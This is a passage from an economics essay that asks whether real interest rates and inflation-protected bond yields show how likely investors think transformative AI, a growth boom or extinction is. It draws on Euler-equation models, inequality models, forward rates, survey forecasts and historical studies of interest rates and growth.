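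The November 2023 academic draft by Chow and colleagues reverses these American results. It reports that greater fear went with higher saving in both the 1990 survey and the studies over time, which would contradict the theory. The original abstracts of the 1990 survey and the 1994 study report that greater fear went with lower saving, as does the earlier essay. The draft correctly reports a negative relationship in a comparison of 19 rich countries in the early 1980s.

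In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) compared countries and estimated that the private saving rate is 4.1 percentage points lower when the share of the population that considers a world war likely is 10% higher. This is hard to believe as a causal effect. If the 10% means ten percentage points, the fall in American fear between 1983 and 1989 should have raised the private saving rate by about nine points, but Americans saved less at the end of the decade than in the middle of it. With only 19 countries, some other difference between them could easily account for much of the result.

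Nuclear war is also an ambiguous case, because it would probably have left survivors. If people had expected to survive with their savings intact, the rare-disaster theory implies they would have saved more. The people in these studies saved less, so they may have expected to die, or expected the bombs to destroy their savings. This suggests that ordinary people respond to a frightening enough catastrophe as the extinction formula predicts, even when experts think humanity would survive.

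Investors during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seem to have been less frightened. Burdekin and Siklos collected daily share prices from the United States, Canada and Mexico and concluded that markets saw very little risk of nuclear weapons being used. Finer found that shares in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles fell further than others. This suggests that investors considered where the missiles might land, but comparing shares cannot show what happened to the interest rate.

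None of this research measures how far real interest rates move when people fear extinction, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no study that does. If some people save less, the economy-wide rate may not rise, because others may lend more. The estimate that a 1% hazard adds one percentage point to the rate therefore rests on the Euler equation, and the evidence on saving supports only the direction of the effect.

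## What happens to interest rates if AI's gains go to owners of capital

The Ramsey rule treats a country as one household, so growth of 30% a year means everyone's consumption grows by 30%. AI might instead make the owners of data centres and robots extremely rich while other people lose their jobs. Average growth would still be high, but a worker who expected to lose her wages would have good reason to save.

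The Euler equation applies separately to each household that can freely save and borrow, and it uses that household's own consumption. A worker who expects her consumption to halve will accept a very low return on a safe bond, however fast the rest of the economy grows. An owner of capital who expects to become rich will want to borrow. The interest rate depends on which assets the two can trade with each other.

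### A boom that workers cannot buy into

Suppose workers consume 60 units this year and owners of capital consume 40. Without AI, both groups will consume 2% more next year. With AI, the workers' consumption will halve to 30 and the owners' will double to 80, so total consumption will rise by 10%. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real rate is 3% if nobody expects AI.

Now suppose everyone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will arrive next year. Expected growth rises from 2% to 2.8%. Before any trading, the workers would lend at any rate above about −7%, and the owners would borrow at any rate below 8%. When neither group wants to trade further, the workers have lent about 1.8 units and the real rate is −0.6%. The prospect of AI has lowered the interest rate even though it has raised expected growth.

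A safe loan pays the same whether or not AI arrives, so lending doesn't solve the workers' problem. Workers need an asset that pays more when AI takes their jobs, such as shares in the owners' companies. If they can buy shares, the two groups can divide the risk so that everyone's consumption grows by 2% without AI and by 10% with it. The real rate is then 3.7%, the same as if the economy were a single household.

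| Chance that AI arrives next year | Expected growth in total consumption | Real rate if workers can buy shares | Real rate if workers can only lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.7% | −0.6% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.7% | −5.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

These rates are extreme because the workers could lose half their consumption in a single year. The last row, where AI is certain, matters most for the bond-market argument. The workers have no risk to insure against, so lending serves them as well as owning shares would. They lend the owners more than a quarter of what they would otherwise consume this year, and the rate follows average growth again. So unequal gains don't lower the interest rate by themselves. In this example, the rate falls because workers are unsure whether AI will arrive and cannot buy shares in it. It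 would also fall if something stopped the owners from borrowing against their future wealth.

### Maresca's two models

The economist Caleb Maresca reaches a similar result with a much fuller model in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In his model, AI can automate most human work. Some households live on their wages and cannot invest in risky capital, so they can save only in safe assets. Maresca writes that these households save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", in a passage that the newsletter writer Byron Gilliam quotes in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their extra savings push the safe interest rate down.

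Under Maresca's baseline calibration, economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe rate falls to near zero. The equity premium widens from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when he assumes that companies adopt AI very quickly, so a trader who watched only the bond market would see little sign of the boom.

The expected return on capital rises steeply in this model, to more than 20%, because the safe rate is near zero and the premium is above 20%. Owners therefore have a strong incentive to borrow at almost no cost and buy more capital. They will leave a gap between the safe rate and the return on capital only if capital is so risky that they fear a bad year would ruin them. The result therefore depends on risk as well as on the workers' exclusion from capital markets. Growth of 11% is also well below the 30% that defines an aligned boom in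 the bond-market argument, so the paper doesn't establish that safe rates would stay low in such a boom.

In his 2025 model, Maresca finds that expectations of AI raise interest rates by far more than the Ramsey rule alone would suggest. Every household in this model can buy capital as well as bonds. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The total supply of labour stays the same, but the wages go to whoever controls the AI workers. Households compete for that control, and those with more capital on the day AI arrives get more of it. Each household's share is proportional to:

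(k/K)^λ

Here k is the household's capital, K is average capital, and λ (lambda) measures how much wealth matters in the competition. If λ is 0, every household receives the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour.

Maresca took the chances of AI arriving in each future year from two sources: the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. These are the interest rates in the first year, while people are still waiting for AI:

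| λ | One-year rate (Cotra) | 30-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | 30-year rate (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

When λ is 0, wealth doesn't matter and there is nothing to compete for. Expected growth alone then raises the 30-year rate but leaves the one-year rate almost unchanged. Both rates are far higher once wealth matters, but making it matter four times as much raises them comparatively little further.

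Bonds have to pay so much because only capital gives its owner a claim on AI labour. Suppose $100 of capital earns 3% over the next year and also carries a 10% chance of a claim worth $130. Ignoring risk, that chance is worth $13, so nobody will hold a $100 bond unless it pays about $16 in interest. If bonds paid less, every household would try to borrow by selling them to buy capital.

The race to save raises interest rates in the model because households consume very little now and expect to consume more later. They initially save around 80% of everything the economy produces, so an extra unit of consumption today is very valuable to them, and they will lend it only for a high return. A one-year rate of 16% goes with consumption growth of about 15%. Without the race, households would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. The race is futile because the households are identical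 and all save the same amount, so none gets ahead.

Maresca acknowledges that saving on this scale is extreme and that real households would respond less. He also assumes a fixed supply of AI labour and leaves a model in which people can build more to later work. If they could, owning capital when AI arrived would matter less, and the race to save would probably be weaker.

The bond yields depend even more on the assumption that bonds don't count in the competition for AI labour. If the allocation of AI labour depended on total wealth, a Treasury bond would carry the same claim as a machine of equal value. Investors would then have no reason to demand a yield above the return on capital, which falls as people accumulate more capital. In practice, someone holding Treasury bonds could sell them and buy AI shares, but if she waited until everyone knew that AI had arrived, the shares would already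 be expensive. Bonds would therefore probably help in the competition, though less than capital bought early.

Workers in both models save more because they expect AI to take their wages. In the 2025 model they can buy the capital that will replace them, so they hold bonds only if the yield is very high. In the 2026 model some workers can't buy capital, so they compete for bonds and drive the yield down. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

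That range includes every real yield on record for US inflation-protected bonds except the negative ones. But today's 30-year real yield of about 3% is strong evidence against a general scramble for AI capital of the kind in the 2025 model, where the 30-year rate exceeds 12%. It is much weaker evidence against the expectations in the 2026 model, under which long yields would hardly move.

### When the rich save more

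AI could also lower interest rates without making workers poorer. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero makes this case in a paper first drafted in December 2025 and revised in July 2026, *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. Workers in his model own no assets and spend their whole wage. Capitalists own everything and value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, so they save more as they grow richer. Once the economy has settled down, the real rate is:

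r = ρ / (1 + κW)

W is the capitalists' wealth and κ (kappa) is how strongly they value holding it. If κ is zero, the rate equals ρ however rich they are. If κW is 1, the rate is half of ρ, and doubling their wealth reduces the rate to a third of ρ.

AI capital does work that people used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to owners of capital. Conventional capital grows alongside it, which raises wages even though workers receive a smaller share of total income. In Caballero's model, the economy can settle with little capital or, if AI is powerful enough, with much more capital and a lower interest rate. It moves from the first state to the second only after a period of excessive optimism, when investors overvalue capital and high share prices encourage companies to invest. If the optimism ends too early, the boom collapses, but if it lasts long enough, the extra capital remains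 after share prices fall.

Interest rates rise during the boom because companies need to finance so much investment, and fall once the capital is in place. A 30-year yield averages the rates over both periods. For instance, investors who expected rates of 5% for ten years and then 1% for twenty would accept a yield of about 2.3%. Caballero considers the fall in long yields around major AI model releases consistent with his account.

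Caballero's model is less helpful for judging a boom of 30% a year. In the model, consumption has stopped growing by the time the interest rate is low, so there is no growth effect to offset. If consumption kept growing at 30%, the capitalists' love of wealth would have to outweigh a growth effect of about 30 percentage points. Caballero doesn't calibrate the model to real data, so it gives no evidence that love of wealth could lower rates by nearly that much.

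Economists also disagree about whether automation lowers returns by enriching savers. Caballero notes that Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) studied how automation raises the return to wealth and makes income and wealth more unequal. Companies that can replace workers with machines want more capital, and its owners may require a higher return to supply it. That return can differ from the safe interest rate. Maresca's 2026 model, for example, combines a high return on capital with a very low return on bonds.

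Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub tried to measure some of these effects in a 2025 paper, summarised in a post on the blog Silicon Continent. In their model, the long-run real interest rate depends on the supply of assets and people's demand to hold them. They estimate that between 1950 and 2024, American demand for assets rose by 415% of GDP and supply by only 31%, which pushed interest rates down. Slower productivity growth accounted for 1.18 percentage points of the fall, so an AI boom that reversed the slowdown would raise rates by about the same amount.

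The blog post also describes how AI would raise rates. Companies would issue more assets as their profits grew and they built data centres. Younger workers, who save less than retired people, would become richer relative to them. The post acknowledges that AI could lower rates by increasing inequality, but describes this as a second-order effect. That judgement is open to question, because the same research lists rising inequality among the reasons why demand for assets grew after 1950. The argument about younger workers also assumes that AI raises their wages, which workers in Maresca's models do not expect.

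### When average growth is a good guide

Economists describe markets as incomplete when people can't insure against everything that might happen to them, such as losing a job. Chow and colleagues rely here on Werning's benchmark model, in which such risks do not change how the real rate responds to growth. The reasoning is easiest to follow if total growth, g, is certain. Let x be the factor by which a household's share of total consumption changes over the year. The Euler equation for a household that lends freely becomes:

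r = ρ + θg − ln E[x^(−θ)]

The last term measures the risk of falling behind other people. If a boom leaves that risk unchanged, the term stays the same and the bond-market argument still holds. Werning's result covers a boom in which everyone's income rises by the same proportion, including that of people who are unlucky for reasons unrelated to growth.

Automation could break this condition, because the boom would increase the risk of falling behind. The formula also shows how much that risk would have to rise to keep interest rates low. Suppose total consumption grows by 30% a year, and each year one household in ten loses 80% of its share to the others. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real rate is about 2.7%, lower than in an ordinary economy growing at 2%. The unlucky households end the year with roughly a quarter of their former consumption. Risks only a little worse than today's would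 offset only a small part of the boom's effect on rates. If θ were higher, smaller losses would be enough to keep rates low.

Investors and officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower saving. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, quoted in Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), thinks households could save less because they expect faster wage growth. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond investment firm PIMCO, suggests that people who fear losing their jobs may save more and want safe assets. It contrasts AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, when income gains were widespread. Either could be right, since a worker may expect AI to raise her wages for some years before it replaces her.

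Even if many workers expect AI to take their jobs, this may not affect Treasury yields much. People with pensions invested in shares already own part of the companies that would profit, so their position is closer to the 2025 model than to the 2026 one. Households with the least access to shares also tend to have the least money to save. To push long yields down, they would have to save a lot more, and their banks or pension providers would have to put the money into long-term bonds. Much of the demand for those bonds comes from insurers, pension funds and foreign governments, whose decisions may have little to do with individual workers' prospects.

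The interest rate also depends on how much owners can borrow. In the two-household example, their borrowing raises the rate to 10.5% when AI is certain but leaves it at −5% when the odds are even, because an owner can safely promise to repay only what she will have if AI never arrives. Chow and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when investors are almost sure of a boom, or when most savers own shares in it. Maresca's 2026 result is more plausible when AI is a serious possibility but far from certain, and when the people who fear it hold much of the economy's savings but little of its capital.

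## Converting a long-term real yield into a probability of transformative AI

Economists can infer the probability investors assign to transformative AI by starting from a bond yield and using the model to find the probability that would produce it. The calculation is simplest if the economy is again a single household, with ρ at 1% and θ at 1.

### Why investors average prices and not yields

If investors are certain that growth will stay at 2%, the 30-year real yield is 3%. If they are certain that 20 ordinary years will precede 10 years of 30% growth, it is 12.3%. If they think the two paths are equally likely, the yield is about 5.1%, well below the midpoint of 7.7%.

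Investors buy the bond at a single price, before they know whether the boom will happen. Economists call the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state the stochastic discount factor, and the price of a safe bond is the average of this factor over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $2.47 today if the boom is certain and $40.66 if there will be no boom. At even odds it is worth the average, $21.56, which gives a yield of 5.1% a year. If the bond yielded 7.7%, it would cost only about $10, and investors would bid up its price.

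If p is the probability of the boom, P₀ the bond's price without it and P₁ the price when it is certain, then:

P = (1 − p)P₀ + pP₁

The yield on a bond that matures in n years is −ln(P)/n. Here are the results for the 30-year bond, in per cent a year:

| Chance of the boom | Average of the two yields | Actual yield | Yield if money were worthless after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.93 | 3.33 | 3.35 |
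| 20% | 4.87 | 3.69 | 3.74 |
| 50% | 7.67 | 5.11 | 5.31 |
| 90% | 11.40 | 9.22 | 10.68 |

Most of the bond's value comes from the future without the boom, in which the repayment is still valuable, so the yield stays close to 3% until the boom becomes quite likely.

### The most that a given probability can add

The last column of the table gives an upper bound. If AI makes an extra dollar worthless, P₁ is zero and the price falls to (1 − p)P₀. The yield then rises by:

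−ln(1 − p)/n

For a 30-year bond, this increase is 0.35 percentage points when p is 10%, 0.74 points when p is 20% and 2.3 points when p is 50%. The formula is exact for extinction but gives only an upper limit for a boom, because people who become very rich still put some small value on an extra dollar. If investors give a boom a 10% chance, the 30-year yield rises by at most 0.35 points, whether they expect growth of 30% or 3,000%.

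The ceiling helps explain Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's 2023 results. They used Cotra's yearly probabilities of transformative AI: 2% a year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. Together these give a 63% chance within 30 years, which puts the ceiling at 3.3 percentage points. Their full model, in which 15% of the AI is unaligned, raises the 30-year rate by about 3.1 points, from 2.8% to 5.9%.

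They also tried much shorter timelines. In their model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, with the same yearly chance afterwards, adds 13 points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance within ten years adds 6.5 points. These figures are so large because the yearly chance continues for the whole life of the bond, which makes transformative AI 98% likely within 30 years in the first case and 88% likely in the second. Someone might instead think that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone within five years, but that if it doesn't, the danger will be over. That belief adds only 2.3 points to a 30-year yield but almost 14 points to a five-year yield, so short bonds are a much better test of it.

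Running the formula backwards requires one more quantity. Let Δ be the gap between the actual yield and the yield there would be without AI, and let m be the value of the bond's repayment in the AI future relative to its value in the ordinary one. Then:

p = (1 − e^(−nΔ)) / (1 − m)

Setting m to zero gives the lowest probability that can account for the gap. The bond-market argument concludes that the probability is low, so it needs an upper limit, which exists only if m is well below 1. In the example with a ten-year boom, m is 0.06 and the two limits are almost equal. If AI brought so many new goods that an extra dollar kept its value, m would be 1, and an ordinary bond yield would be compatible with any probability.

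### Forward rates show when investors expect AI

A 30-year yield combines 30 years of expectations into one figure, and forward rates separate them. A forward rate is the interest rate implied today for one future period, and investors find it by comparing bonds of neighbouring maturities. If a 20-year bond yields 3% and a 30-year bond yields 5.1%, the last ten years of the 30-year bond must pay about 9.3% a year.

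In the example with even odds, the forward rate is 3% for the first 20 years. It jumps to 16% in year 21, when the boom would begin, then falls to about 9% in year 25 and 5% in year 30. It falls because each further year of the boom reduces the repayment's value in the scenario with a boom, until nearly all the bond's value comes from the scenario without one. The jump therefore marks the boom's expected start date, and it is much easier to see than the two-point rise in the 30-year yield.

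Investors rarely agree on a date for transformative AI. If they think AI is equally likely to cause extinction in every year, the forward rate rises by the same amount at every maturity, with no jump. Cotra's probabilities would make the forward rate increase gradually with maturity, since the yearly probability doubles between the 2020s and the late 2030s.

The Federal Reserve reported TIPS yields for 2 December 2026 of 2.72% at five years, 2.91% at ten, 3.14% at 20 and 3.28% at 30. From these one can estimate the real rate for each period:

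| Period | Approximate forward rate |
|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 2.7% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 3.1% |
| Years 11 to 20 | 3.4% |
| Years 21 to 30 | 3.6% |

The estimates are rough because the published yields are for bonds that pay interest every six months. Accounting for those payments would raise the last figure to about 3.8%.

The forward rates rise gradually, without a jump. If fear of extinction explained all of a 0.2-point difference between the second and third decades, investors would think extinction only about two percentage points more likely in the third decade than in the second. Even that may be an overestimate, because lenders usually want a term premium, extra compensation for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The forward rates are therefore evidence against investors widely expecting AI to transform the economy around a particular year in the 2030s or 2040s.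 They are much weaker evidence against investors expecting that it could happen at any time, because that expectation would raise all the rates together.

### What the yields of December 2026 imply

Converting a yield into a probability requires an assumption about what the yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI. This baseline can't be observed, so the table compares several candidates with the 30-year yield of 3.28%, treating the bond as a single payment at maturity. The first three columns of results give the implied chance of a boom that fills the last ten of the 30 years, and the last column gives the implied chance of extinction at any time before the bond matures.

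| Assumed yield without AI | Boom, θ = 0.5 | Boom, θ = 1 | Boom, θ = 2 | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 66% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6% | 53% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| 2.58% | 25% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| 2.8% | 18% | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| 3.0% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| 3.28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All of these baselines are defensible. According to FRED, the 30-year TIPS yield averaged about 1% for much of the 2010s, was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and averaged 2.58% in December 2025. Chow and colleagues' model gives 2.8% without AI, and the Ramsey rule gives 3% with growth of 2%.

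The baseline matters far more than θ. Over most of the table, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the baseline changes the implied probability by two or three percentage points, and economists disagree about the baseline by much more than that. Past yields are a poor guide to the baseline because central banks were buying bonds on a huge scale in the 2010s, and investors may already have been pricing in some chance of transformative AI by 2025.

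Theory doesn't give a more reliable baseline. With ρ at 1% and growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a baseline of 2% if θ is 0.5, 3% if θ is 1 and 5% if θ is 2. The implied probability of a boom is then 42%, 9% or negative, respectively. The same problem affects the yields of 2022. If the baseline was 2.8%, as in Chow and colleagues' model, the actual yield of 1.6% implied a probability of extinction of about −43%. Chow and colleagues know that their simple model overstates the level of the rate, so they estimate only how much AI would add to it. That is reasonable for predicting how yields would respond to a change in beliefs, but it doesn't show how much of today's yield already comes from AI.

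Yields in 2026 show how easily the method can mislead. The 30-year yield averaged 2.66% in April, so most of the rise to 3.28% took less than eight months. Someone who used December 2025 as the baseline would conclude that investors had come to see a one-in-five chance of a boom or extinction. Ten-year yields also rose, from an average of 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October, according to FRED, and then to 2.91% on 2 December. If fear of extinction had caused the whole increase since June, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years by seven percentage points in about six months.

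Inflation and monetary policy are again a more ordinary explanation. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a German market report on the 10-year TIPS auction of 19 November, notes that American consumer prices had risen 3.8% in a year and that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. The auction yield of 2.903% was the highest for that maturity since July 2002. Even a modest effect from tighter monetary policy would account for all the probability in the middle rows of the table.

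One can calculate how low the baseline would have to be for investors to hold a given belief, which avoids the need to choose a baseline. The table uses the increases from Chow and colleagues' model.

| Investors' belief, as of 2023 | Rise in 30-year rate | Baseline needed at end of 2022 | Baseline needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points | 0.5% | 2.2% |
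| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 points | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% chance within 10 years | 6.5 points | −4.9% | −3.2% |
| 50% chance within 5 years | 13.0 points | −11.4% | −9.7% |

The last two rows remain very hard to believe. Nothing in the history of TIPS suggests that 30-year real yields would be −3% without AI, let alone −10%. In their essay, Chow and colleagues also concluded that markets did not expect any timeline as short as Cotra's. This was a fair inference when her timeline required a baseline of −1.5%. It is weaker now that the required baseline is 0.2%, since 30-year TIPS have yielded less than that, though only in unusual times. A 20% chance by 2043 is easily consistent with the current yield.

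### Other futures that could hide behind the same yield

The columns for θ of 1, θ of 2 and extinction differ by three percentage points at most. With a baseline of 1.6%, a yield of 3.28% could reflect a 42% chance of a boom, a 40% chance of extinction or any mixture of the two. The calculation therefore cannot show which outcome investors expect. This is true even at low values of θ, where the two effects differ more, because a larger chance of a boom produces the same yield as a smaller chance of extinction.

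The timing of the boom is equally hard to infer from the yield. If the boom began only two years before the bond matured, people would not yet be much richer, and at a θ of 1 the probability would have to be more than twice as high to produce the same yield. The table's percentages are therefore chances that AI arrives early enough to affect the yield substantially, and investors could be much more confident that it will arrive eventually.

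Yields also fall if investors fear that growth will stop. With θ at 1, an 11% chance that growth drops to zero immediately and stays there for 30 years offsets the effect of a 10% chance of the ten-year boom. Chow and colleagues combined Cotra's timelines with a 20% chance that the economy would stagnate by 2053, which they considered too pessimistic, and the 30-year rate still rose by 2.1 percentage points. Fear of stagnation can therefore offset the effect of a modest chance of transformative AI more easily than that of a large one.

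Chow and colleagues also estimated expected growth directly from past data, without a model of AI. On their fitted line, the American 10-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British yield of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%. They warned that this took the data "far too seriously". For the yield of 2.91% in December 2026, the same line would give American growth of about 4% a year for ten years, the fastest decade since the 1960s, even though the increase in yields probably owes much to inflation and monetary policy.

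### How the results compare with stated forecasts

Surveys avoid the baseline problem because researchers can ask people directly what they expect. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Halperin and Trammell, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with exceptional records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They forecast American growth first without assuming a particular AI scenario, then under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

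In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days. Such AI is at least as capable as the AGI in the bond-market argument. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
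| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist expects growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. Respondents thought companies would take a long time to adopt the technology, as they did with electricity and computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips and an ageing population.

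These forecasts would barely affect bond yields. For an investor with a θ of 1 who sees a 14% chance of 3.5% growth for 30 years and otherwise expects 2%, the 30-year yield rises by less than 0.2 points. If all investors raised their growth forecast from the 2% in most official projections to the economists' 2.5%, the yield would rise by 0.5 points. That would account for most of the increase during 2026, but there is no sign that investors changed their forecasts that much in a single year.

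Ordinary yields fit what most economists say about growth, but they don't show that investors doubt AGI. An investor could be sure that AI will soon outperform people at most work and still expect growth of 3.5%. How common this combination of beliefs is depends on why people disagree about AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates, including an extra 1.5% of growth a year from Goldman Sachs economists and 2.8% from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Karger and colleagues report Cunningham's view that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. If he is right, investors who expected AGI would also expect very fast growth, and ordinary yields would be evidence against both. But in their own survey, Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement about long-run growth concerns the effects of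 highly capable AI. Their result favours reading bond yields as evidence about an economic boom and not about AI capabilities.

The survey is less informative about growth of 30%. Karger and colleagues counted any growth rate above 10% as 10% when they combined the probability distributions, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Some AI experts forecast much faster growth. A median also doesn't show the views of a small group who expect extraordinary growth. Bond yields are little better for detecting small probabilities, since a 2% chance of an extreme boom adds at most 0.07 percentage points to the 30-year yield.

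More extreme forecasts show how much the probability matters. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts several well-known predictions into growth scenarios. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate becomes an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. With θ at 1, investors certain that Aschenbrenner was right would demand a 30-year real yield of about 27%. If they gave his forecast a 10% chance and Acemoglu's a 90% chance, the yield would rise by less than half a percentage point.

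The same work quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Someone who agreed with him could still give an unremarkable growth forecast in a survey. The risk of extinction would raise bond yields, but a 10% chance of his scenario within 30 years would add only 0.35 percentage points, about as much as a 10% chance of Aschenbrenner's boom.

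## What historical studies found about interest rates and realised growth

The calculations that turn a bond yield into a probability assume that the real rate rises by θ percentage points for each point of expected growth, and that θ is near 1. Economists have looked for this relationship in records going back as far as the Middle Ages. Most have found it weak or unstable, and several have found that real rates were lower when growth was faster.

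Inflation-linked bonds are too recent for this work, so historical studies subtract inflation from ordinary interest rates. For most of the period these studies cover, nobody recorded the inflation rate that lenders expected, so economists must estimate it. They also compare interest rates with actual growth, which can differ from what lenders expected.

### A century of American data

Hansen and Seshadri (2013), in *Uncovering the Relationship between Real Interest Rates and Economic Growth*, used American data from 1901 to 2011. Their interest rate is the yield on long-term government bonds until 1937, and after that the rate on new bonds that the Treasury issues to the Social Security trust fund. They subtracted each year's actual inflation and compared the resulting real rate with growth in productivity, real wages and GDP, with GDP figures starting in 1930. They wanted to estimate the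 long-run correlation, which is the correlation between averages of the real rate and growth over very long periods.

Two statistical methods and three measures of growth gave six estimates. All were negative, ranging from −0.09 to −0.32 with an average of −0.20, but none differed significantly from zero. Taken at face value, the average implies that an extra percentage point of GDP growth goes with a real rate about 0.36 points lower, whereas the Ramsey rule with θ = 1 predicts a rate one point higher.

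The data are too noisy to settle the matter. For the correlation between GDP growth and the real rate, one of the two methods gives a 90% confidence interval from −0.66 to 0.56. By Hansen and Seshadri's conversion, a correlation of 0.56 would mean that each point of growth adds one point to the real rate, so the GDP data cannot rule out a θ of 1. The productivity data, which cover the whole period, are less favourable to that value, because the top of their interval corresponds to about 0.6 points.

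Real rates calculated from actual inflation can also differ greatly from the rates lenders expected. In 1947, American consumer prices rose by about 14% while the yield on long-term Treasury bonds was below 2.5%. This gives a real rate of about −12% for that year, although few lenders can have expected to lose so much.

Hansen and Seshadri also estimated growth from interest rates, as the bond-market argument does. They estimated that when the real rate is one percentage point higher, GDP growth is 0.11 points lower. The 10-year real yield rose by about 1.1 points between January 2023 and August 2026. Their estimate implies that growth would be about 0.1 points slower after such a rise, while the line that Chow and colleagues fitted to inflation-linked bonds implies that it would be more than one point faster. Neither result is precise enough to use as a forecast.

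Other studies of the United States provide no stronger evidence that interest rates rise with growth. *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run* (Lunsford, 2017) found a negative correlation between productivity growth and real interest rates from 1914 to 2016, and almost none since the Second World War. *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2019) tested a longer list of possible influences, using annual data mostly from 1890 to 2016, and also found no positive correlation with productivity.

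Demographic measures were more closely correlated with real rates. Rates were higher when the hours worked by the labour force were growing quickly, and lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, the years in which people save most. Total output can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour, but only growth in hours went with higher rates in these data. Growth in hours is poor evidence for a high θ, because the Ramsey rule concerns consumption per person, which extra workers need not increase. An AI boom would mainly raise output per hour of human work, and Lunsford and West found no positive link between that kind of growth and real rates.

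### Central banks and the short run

The relationship between real interest rates and growth could also depend on how long a period economists study. Tight monetary policy raises real rates and slows growth, so economists who looked only at years when a central bank was fighting inflation would find higher rates alongside lower growth, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts. Over several decades, growth returns to its trend and the effect of monetary policy should average out, leaving the positive effect of expected growth on real rates.

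In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015) looked for that positive effect. They collected short-term interest rates, mostly set by central banks, for 17 countries, in some cases from the early nineteenth century. To estimate expected inflation, they predicted each year's inflation from the previous year's, using an equation that they re-estimated on the latest 30 years of data. They then averaged real rates and GDP growth over business cycles and over decades. They also used a shorter data set to compare rich countries with one another since 1971.

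| Data | Correlation | Correlation after removing some observations |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7 business cycles ending 1969–2007 | −0.40 | +0.32 without the cycle ending in 1981 |
| US, 29 business cycles ending 1873–2007 | +0.23 | −0.23 without those ending in 1920 and 1948 |
| US, ten-year averages, quarterly postwar data | +0.39 | −0.19 without the years after 2007 |
| US, ten-year averages, annual data | −0.25 | +0.31 without 1930–1950 |
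| Comparison of countries, 1984–2014 | +0.42 | Negative without Australia |

The figure of 0.42 comes from Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015), a blog post that summarises the research.

The cycle that ended in 1981 fits the tight-money account well. It lasted little more than a year, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply to bring down inflation. The cycles that ended in 1920 and 1948 push the correlation in the opposite direction. Each followed a world war, when arms production stopped and inflation exceeded interest rates, so growth and real rates were both low. This appears to support the Ramsey rule, but the causes had just as little to do with savers' expectations as in 1981.

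In the table, the correlation between interest rates and growth changes sign as easily in ten-year averages as in business-cycle averages, depending on which wars, slumps and inflations the sample includes. If monetary policy were the only complication, the correlation would be negative over short periods and positive over long ones. Even in the short run, tight money may not reliably produce a negative correlation, because central banks also raise rates during booms. Lee and Werner (2022), in *Are lower rates really associated with higher growth*, examined 19 industrialised and emerging economies and found that nominal interest rates were not negatively correlated with economic activity.

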